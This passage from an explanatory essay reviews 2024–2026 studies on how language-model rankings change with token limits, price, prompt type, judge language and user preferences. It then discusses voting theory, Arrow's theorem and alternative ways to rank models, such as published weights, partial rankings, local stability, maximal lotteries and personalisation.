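Speed and energy use differ even more than forecasting skill. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AI system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is ten times faster than the centre's physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The time and money needed to run a language model depend in large part on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it produces, so a user who needs a quick or cheap answer can set a limit on tokens.

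*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models at seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows which model led at selected limits and whether its lead was significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Limit | Leader | Runner-up | Significant? |
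|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen3 32B, 80.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
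| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report reversals on all three tests. The reversal on GSM8K is real. The leader changes between 256 and 512 tokens, and although the new leader's advantage at 512 could be chance, by 1,024 it is far too large to be chance. On MATH-500, Llama is clearly better at 1,024 tokens, but the two models are too close to separate at 4,096, so the data don't establish a reversal. On GPQA, the smallest model's lead at 512 tokens has little practical importance, because the questions have four options and both leading models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

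The results also depend on how the study scores unfinished answers. It counts them as wrong, which is fair to a user with a strict limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen did not finish its answers to 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished within that limit, Qwen had the most correct answers. A user who can wait for longer answers may therefore prefer a model that scores poorly under the limit.

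The models sometimes answered a question correctly under one limit and incorrectly under a higher one, which Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute to overthinking. For one model, this happened on up to 19% of the questions even when they looked only at complete answers. But they describe the limit as a cut-off, and they set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, so raising the limit should not change an answer that was already complete. Run-to-run variation in the hosted models seems a more likely explanation, and it would add some noise to every score in the table.

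### When a cheaper model is the better buy

Price can reverse a ranking even when one model solves more tasks than another. For example, a user might prefer a model that completes 65% of their coding tasks to one that completes 85% at ten times the price per attempt.

Let an attempt with the expensive model cost 1 unit and an attempt with the cheap one 0.1, and let a solved task be worth V. If failures cost nothing more, the average gain per task is

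Cheap model: 0.65V − 0.1

Expensive model: 0.85V − 1.

The cheap model is the better buy when 0.2V is less than 0.9, so when a solved task is worth less than 4.5 times the price of an attempt with the expensive one. If each failure also costs D, for instance because a programmer has to find and undo the mistake, the cheap model is better when V + D is less than 4.5. If an attempt with the expensive model costs $1, the average gains are:

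| Value of a solved task | Extra cost of a failure | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0 | $1.85 | $1.55 |
| $3 | $3 | $0.80 | $1.10 |
| $20 | $0 | $12.90 | $16.00 |

So two users who each value a solved task at $3 should choose differently if a failure costs one of them nothing and the other $3. The crossing point also depends on the success rates, which vary by type of task.

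The calculation also assumes one attempt per task. A user who can easily check the results could try the cheap model first and pay for the expensive one only after a failure. This costs 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45 on average and should solve at least as many tasks as sending every task to the expensive model, so it is the better option for such users.

Huang made a similar calculation for tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Among four systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate. But OpenAI's o4-mini ranks first if each dollar of cost is counted as a loss of more than 5.14 percentage points of success, which is equivalent to valuing a completed task at less than about $19.50. This threshold is very uncertain because the test didn't clearly establish a difference in success rate between any two of the systems.

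Legal and safety requirements can change the order too. In *ML Compass*, Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ranked models for general conversation and for healthcare by their predicted value to an organisation with a given budget and minimum standards. These rankings could differ materially from ones based on capability alone. Unlike a higher cost, failing such a requirement excludes a model however good its other results are.

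### Different prompts

Some users mostly write code and others mostly write stories. To find out how this affects rankings, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed about 140,000 votes from LMArena. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry method to ten models, with each model's score depending on the prompt's tags, such as mathematics or creativity. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model's rank, which most leaderboards don't provide.

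In their results, Grok-4 ranks first for prompts with a combination of creative tags and tenth for prompts with the tags of a complex coding task, with no other place in either interval. Each of the other nine models is therefore worse than Grok-4 for one type of prompt and better for the other. Qwen-Max shows the opposite pattern, ranking second for complex coding (interval 1 to 3) and ninth for creative prompts (4 to 10).

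Grok-4's last place on complex coding prompts, which have six tags in this analysis, depends on the assumption that the tags' effects can be added together. On prompts with only the code tag, Grok-4 ranks fifth, with an interval from third to eighth. People who ask for stories may also have different tastes from people who ask for code, so the results don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the voter.

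Most of the other changes in rank are too uncertain to confirm. For prompts with only the mathematics tag, four models have rank intervals that run from first to seventh place. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are in the top five for all ten tags, so either is a low-risk choice for people who write many kinds of prompt.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also used votes on five older models to examine how rankings vary with prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. The estimated ranks change as prompts get longer, but beyond 1,127 tokens every model could have any rank from first to fifth. We therefore can't tell from these votes which model is best for users with long prompts, although a chart of the estimates alone would suggest that they need a different model.

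### The 115 voters

The most striking claim of disagreement between users comes from *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which used an early set of votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Of 13,383 users, the study kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. It ranked the models separately for each user and measured the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one.

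Gârbacea and colleagues did this with two rating methods. Elo updates ratings after each vote, with larger changes for more surprising results, while Bradley–Terry fits all the votes at once. The mean correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

However, few votes per user would produce low correlations even if everyone had the same tastes. The average user wrote 59 different prompts, and the data cover 20 models. If each prompt led to one vote between two models, each model took part in about six votes per user. Suppose the models' true win rates, identical for all users, are spread evenly from 25% to 75%. These win rates have a standard deviation of 0.144, and a win rate estimated from six votes has a typical error of 0.195. The expected correlation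 between one user's results and the true win rates is then about

0.144 / √(0.144² + 0.195²) = 0.59.

For a user with 25 votes, the study's minimum, the same calculation gives an expected correlation of 0.43. The typical user probably had fewer votes than the average of 59, which was raised by one user who wrote 380 prompts. With 40 votes, the expected correlation is 0.52, or 0.43 if the true win rates run only from 30% to 70%. The calculation is rough, but it shows that chance could explain most or all of the gap between the Elo result and perfect agreement.

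The Bradley–Terry figure is even harder to interpret. Both figures come from the same people and the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why one is 0.43 and the other 0.04. The Bradley–Terry method is probably unreliable with so few votes. If a model wins or loses every vote, no finite score fits best, and its rank depends on the software's settings. An average model with three votes has a 25% chance of winning or losing all of them.

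Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages away. They also found that only 9.6% of users had a Bradley–Terry correlation significantly different from zero, compared with 42.6% for Elo. Most of the other users cast too few votes to tell whether they agree with the majority.

Splitting each user's votes in half would give a better test of whether tastes differ. If they do, the rankings from one person's two halves should agree more with each other than with rankings from the same number of other people's votes. Tastes probably differ somewhat, since users write about different topics and Grok-4's rank depends strongly on the type of prompt. But the data from the 115 voters don't show how much.

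### Reversals that come from the judge

Many benchmarks use a language model instead of people to score answers. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the work of coding agents on 55 tasks, with instructions in eight languages, and ranked these judges by the average score each gave. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, one judge gave higher scores than the other in one language and lower scores in another language. GPT-4o scored the work 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish, on a 100-point scale.

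All seven reversals remained significant after a correction for testing 15 pairs. But for each pair, Mahmood and colleagues also searched the eight languages for the two that showed the strongest reversal, and their correction doesn't account for that search. Multiplying each p-value by eight is a simple, cautious way to account for it, and leaves five significant reversals. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 remains significant by a wide margin.

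These reversals are real, but a judge that gives higher scores may just be more lenient, not better, so they don't mean that a Spanish speaker should prefer a different judge from an English speaker. The study does show that a leaderboard could change with the language of the judge's instructions even if the answers stay the same. In a second experiment, Mahmood and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores to remove these language-specific differences. The judges' combined verdicts then matched human preferences 76.6% of the time, up from 68.7%, which suggests that at least some of the differences were errors.

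Huang found a similar effect in AgentRewardBench, a collection of tasks that agents carried out on websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts judged which tasks succeeded, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the success rate by 7.9 points on average. Someone who agrees with the experts has no reason to prefer GPT-4o on this evidence, so the reversal reflects a difference in measurement rather than a difference between users.

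### Leaders that stay first

In some rankings, the same model stays first however the criteria are weighted. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, had ten models write test questions for one another and answer them. They combined the scores for the two roles using five different weightings, from questions alone to answers alone. GPT-5.5 came first every time because it was the best at both writing questions and answering them, and a model that leads on every criterion leads under any weighting of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from second place to fifth when question-writing counted for a quarter of the score.

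Chen and colleagues also ran a separate tournament for each of six subjects. When all six counted equally, no model moved more than one place from its rank in a tournament where the models chose the subjects. GPT-5.5 was first or second in every subject. GPT-5.2 was ninth or tenth in five subjects and first in humanities and social science, but that first place may well be luck, because the models answered 98.3% of the questions in that subject correctly and so differed little in their scores.

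Huang's reanalysis includes two other leaderboards where the top system stays first. On DataAgentBench, which tests how well agents answer questions about data, the leader is the same when every dataset counts equally, although some scores move by up to 9.2 points. On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 pairs among the top 12 systems also keep a clear winner. But that leaderboard publishes only aggregate results, so Huang could not check how much the scores depend on individual tasks.

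A ranking that holds under every weighting researchers tried may still reverse for some users. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on nine measures of how well they use financial data tools. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the top three places. They remained the top three when the researchers left out any one measure, gave equal weight to four groups of measures, or used the median. Using a different judge model swapped only two pairs of adjacent models in the full ranking.

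Users can still disagree about which model in this stable group is best. GPT-5.4 scores highest on the factual correctness of the final answer, with 3.00 out of 5 compared with 2.65 for Opus. Opus scores higher on seven of the other eight measures, including the choice of tools and the logical order of steps. On these averages, a user who gives correctness more than about 48% of the total weight and divides the rest equally should choose GPT-5.4. Cao and colleagues never tried a weighting this uneven, but someone who reads only the final answer might well use one. Opus scores at least as high as Sonnet on all nine averages, so no choice of weights can put Sonnet ahead.

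## How should models be ranked when users disagree?

If one model dominates another, as A and B both dominate C, a fair ranking should put the dominant model higher. Ranking models by a weighted average of users' losses does this whenever every user has a positive weight. The choice of weights then affects the order only of pairs like A and B, on which users disagree.

Some common measures fail even this test. The earlier forecaster who was certain and right about rain on 99% of days dominates a constant forecast of 50%, but has a worse expected calibration error.

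A vote may seem the obvious way to rank the remaining pairs, but majorities can contradict each other. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real example from three older language models that answered questions on formal logic. Suppose three users are choosing among these models, and each cares about only one thing:

| User cares about | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
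|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

Two of the three users prefer GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, two prefer Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5, and two prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The majority preferences form a circle, so whichever model is ranked first, there is another model that two users prefer to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the same test.

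### Arrow's theorem

Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others, as in the earlier illustration with three classifiers. Gordienko and colleagues found real cases of this. They averaged the ranks of 15 models for accuracy, speed and length on questions about world history, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped a place for speed. This put GPT-3.5 fourth and Claude fifth. Additions like this one reversed the order of two models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

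In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such flaw. With at least two voters and three models, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one model to another, that model ranks higher.
- The order of two models depends only on how the voters order those two.
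- No single voter always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition and average ranks fail the third. The voters can also be metrics, as in Gordienko and colleagues' work, or a benchmark's tasks, as in Zhang and Hardt's *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks that combine a ranking from each task, not to those that average scores. The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores or losses because the average uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. But the sizes help only if a unit of loss means the same for every voter.

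### When majority voting works

Arrow's first condition requires a voting method to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real disagreements may be more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns of disagreement under which majority voting gives a ranking without circles and also meets Arrow's other conditions.

- **Single-peaked:** The models can stand in a line, for instance from smallest to largest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
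- **Group-separable:** Any three or more models split into two groups that no voter mixes. Each voter puts one whole group above the other, though voters may differ on which.
- **Nearly unanimous:** Any two voters disagree about at most one pair.

The proofs for the first two patterns need an odd number of voters. A line prevents a circle of three because the middle model is never anyone's last choice, while each model in the circle above is somebody's last choice.

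Majority voting also avoids circular rankings when users differ only in their decision thresholds and no two models' loss curves cross more than once. For any pair of models, the users who prefer one model then all have thresholds on the same side of the crossing, and the side that includes the user with the median threshold has the majority. Ties aside, the majority therefore ranks every pair as that median user does, and one person's ranking can't be circular. With 55 surgeons and 45 clinics, the median user is a surgeon, so A ranks first however much the clinics lose.

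Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real benchmarks fit the three patterns, using the HELM project's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. The single-peaked pattern held in every subject for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but for 33% of those that included speed or length.

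The high figure is not very reassuring, because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly an answer must match the expected one, so their rankings agree closely and hardly need a voting rule to combine them. With one accuracy metric plus speed and length, majority voting still gave a ranking without circles in 81% of cases, since the patterns guarantee such a ranking but aren't required for one. The choice of metrics also implicitly sets how much each quality counts. If the formal logic example had three accuracy metrics that agreed, they would decide every vote and the circle would disappear.

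The patterns are rarer outside MMLU. Only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, fit one of them, although 40 had a majority ranking without circles. On another 21, one model beat every other model, which is enough for someone who needs only a winner. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The shortlist excluded at least one model on 18 of these datasets.

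### Publishing the weights

A tester can instead decide how much each user's loss counts, and publish the decision. In the group of 55 surgeons and 45 clinics, suppose each unit of a surgeon's loss counts s times as much as a unit of a clinic's. The total losses are

A: 55 × 4s + 45 × 8 = 220s + 360

B: 55 × 8s + 45 × 2 = 440s + 90.

B ranks first if all losses count equally, and A ranks first if s is above 270/220, or about 1.23. If a tester publishes this break-even value with the ranking, readers who would choose a different s can see whether it changes the result.

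We can't work out s from tests of the models or from the users' thresholds, which is a problem with any average score. Somebody has to judge it, and the people whose losses count for less may reasonably object. Choosing a standard score hides this judgement but doesn't avoid it, and even well-chosen weights can't suit everyone.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

A partial ranking needs no such judgement. The tester reports which models dominate which others and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. However, this may not narrow a buyer's choice much. Among the ten forecasters of world events, only three of 45 pairs had an order that held for every user. A buyer could rule out forecasters 6, 8 and 10 but would still have seven to choose from.

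Even a rough idea of a buyer's threshold can help rank the models. A hospital with a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20% can rule out A, because B is better throughout that range. A partial ranking is therefore more useful if the tester also publishes the loss curves, so buyers can compare the models over their own range of thresholds.

Some testers already group models into tiers, but they do so because they have too little data to separate the models, not because users disagree. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples the tasks of 14 benchmarks to see how much the ranks change, and finds more than one model in the leading tier on 12 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, the leading tier has 13 models, and the top three came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resamples. More tasks could separate these models, but they would not make the surgeon and the clinic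 agree. Anyone who leaves two models unranked should therefore explain whether the data are too few or the users differ.

### Giving minorities a place near the top

People often try the first few models on a leaderboard and keep the one they like. For them, the order matters less than whether the top few include something suitable. Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a condition called local stability. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model x outside it,

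share of users who prefer x to all k models ≤ 1/k.

A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet this condition for every k. In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. A top three of a, b and c fails the condition because 40% of users, which is more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f fixes this because the set then includes every user's favourite.

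To choose k models, the algorithm first picks about k/2 that suit many users. It sets those users aside, picks about k/4 models for the rest, then k/8, and so on. A set suits a user if they like their favourite model in it at least as much as their favourite in about a quarter of other sets drawn at random. Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users for the next. To build a full ranking, the algorithm chooses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and joins them together.

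Each sampled user must make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors. That is far fewer than a full ranking of a long list would need, but more than most voters made in the early Chatbot Arena data. The algorithm must also choose which models each user compares, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on existing votes.

They tested it on simulated users instead. Each of the 20 largest categories of LMArena prompts became a cluster of users whose rankings varied around the ranking for that category. The usual Bradley–Terry ranking broke the condition at k = 5, and also at k = 4 when users within a cluster were most alike. The new rankings met it for every k. However, the simulation assumes that people's tastes divide the same way prompt categories do.

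The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits the share of users who prefer an outside model to about 16/k for a single set of k models and 64/k for the top k of a full ranking. For a set of 16 models or a ranking's top 64, the limit is about 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Local stability also puts no restriction on first place, because 1/k is 100% when k is 1, and a locally stable ranking can place a model below one that everyone likes less. If everyone prefers a to b and b to z, the ranking a, z, b is locally stable, since nobody prefers b to a. Swapping z and b fixes this. Such a swap never breaks local stability, because anyone who prefers an outside model to all of the new top k models also preferred it to all of the old ones.

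*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a set of winners. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time against any rival. In the circle of three models above, each gets a probability of one third.

Such a lottery can depend heavily on who votes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, by the same margin. If 51% of the users speak English, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get almost half each, although model 3 is the English speakers' last choice.

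Khalaf and colleagues therefore maximise the lowest win rate in any group. In this example, that means choosing model 1 with a probability of two thirds and model 2 with a probability of one third, whatever the mix of languages. The lowest win rate in either group is then 40%, compared with 20% if model 1 is always used. When they divided LMArena votes into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery used four models. The result still depends on which groups the tester thinks to protect.

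### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues built an interactive leaderboard from the LMArena votes. Users choose from a tree of prompt topics, give some topics more weight, read sample prompts and see how the ranking changes. Rankings can differ greatly between topics. For example, none of the eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis.

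Ten people with experience of AI models tried it in 45-minute interviews, each looking for the best of ten models for a particular job. One, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they chose. Several removed subtopics that looked relevant until they read the details. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it came from very few votes. Another gave little weight to a model's trouble comparing decimals, since the students could probably manage that themselves.

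The participants clearly used judgement, but the study did not test whether they ended up with better models. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights out of narrow aims or incomplete understanding. Small samples are another problem, because their most detailed level splits 135,634 votes on 53 models across 400 topics, leaving about 13 votes per model in a typical topic. Other people's votes also may not measure what a user needs. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time.

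A platform could also choose for each user. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes from the same site to estimate how much users' tastes vary. It then simulates users and predicts how often each would prefer a personalised response to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

| Method | Responses generated | Predicted win rate |
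|---|---|---|
| Choose a model from the prompt | 1 | 50% |
| Choose a model from the prompt and 40 past choices | 1 | 54% |
| Give each user one model, with tastes fully known | 1 | 55% |
| Pick the best of ten models' responses for the average user | 10 | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten models' responses for this user | 10 | 65% |
| Describe the user's tastes to Gemini | 1 | 68% |
| Pick the best of six models' responses, with and without such a description | 12 | 77% |

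The last two rows come from a subset of 100 prompts. For 53% of users, the best single model was not Gemini. But giving every user their own best model raised the win rate only to 55%, so Gemini would not be much worse for many of that 53%.

Much of the gain from using ten models comes from having ten responses to choose from. Picking the best of ten Gemini responses for each user wins 61% of the time. Describing the user's tastes to one model wins more often and needs only one response, so it could be the most practical option in the table, depending on how much users value the links it adds. Links account for 42% of its gain over a fresh response without the description, and they raise the estimates whether or not they work. If links were worth nothing, its win rate would fall to 61%, below the 64% for choosing among ten models.

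All these win rates are predictions that no new votes have confirmed. They also assume that a person's tastes stay the same from one request to the next, which Fradkin and colleagues could not check. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the exact figures. Pleasing users is also different from serving them well. When the platform chooses among ten responses for each user, the models it picks average 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 70 for Gemini.

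### The case for one public ranking

A single ranking is easy to understand, and it gives developers a common goal. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) calls benchmarks the keystone that holds the machine-learning community together. Fixed weights also make it harder for developers to advertise whichever weighting puts their own model first.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adds a statistical argument for a single ranking. Developers test many versions of a model on the same questions and build on the ones that score well, so some of their progress is luck with those questions. A leaderboard that has one ranking and reports only new records reveals little that developers can exploit. If users can weight several criteria as they like, many more versions can be best for someone, and each report reveals more about the hidden questions.

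With one ranking, the number of questions needed for reliable results provably grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough criteria, it grows in the worst case with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. The number of criteria needed to reach this worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

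To show the effect on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi created thousands of fake entries that each sent every question at random to one of two language models. They then combined the entries that received encouraging feedback into a final entry. When the feedback showed the task scores of every undominated entry, in 95% of trials the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the feedback showed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials.

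This is a serious objection to interactive leaderboards and to partial rankings that publish the scores of all undominated models. However, it is based on a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 entries on each benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Allowing comparisons on only one criterion at a time would greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but users who care about a mixture of criteria could not make the comparison they want.

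A single ranking distorts model development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers who finish with several versions of a model, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can decide which version they release. Users whose needs differ from those of the leaderboard's voters may then never get the version that suits them. Developers can also gain from luck. In an experiment on the Arena leaderboard, entering identical copies of a model and keeping the best result raised its score.

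### Separate results for each group

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose reporting how useful a system is to each kind of user, for each goal and setting. They define usefulness as a change in what people can do:

usefulness = ability after using the system − ability before.

In one hypothetical example, a company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The assistant does well on the usual measures, with 89% of test problems solved and tasks finished 32% faster. But its usefulness is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, who lose skills by relying on it, and −0.5 for security review. If 70% of the engineers were senior and the rest junior, the average would be +0.19, and the company might buy the assistant for everyone. If the company saw separate results for each group, it could give the assistant only to senior engineers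 and check their code more carefully.

Such studies are slow and expensive, and every extra group or goal leaves fewer people in each comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to predict long-term effects in days instead of months. They acknowledge that simulated users built from language models may share the blind spots of the system under test. They would therefore first check the simulations against data from real deployments, and would never approve a system on simulations alone. They also recommend that testers name the groups and measures in advance, which would make it harder to report only the groups that benefit.
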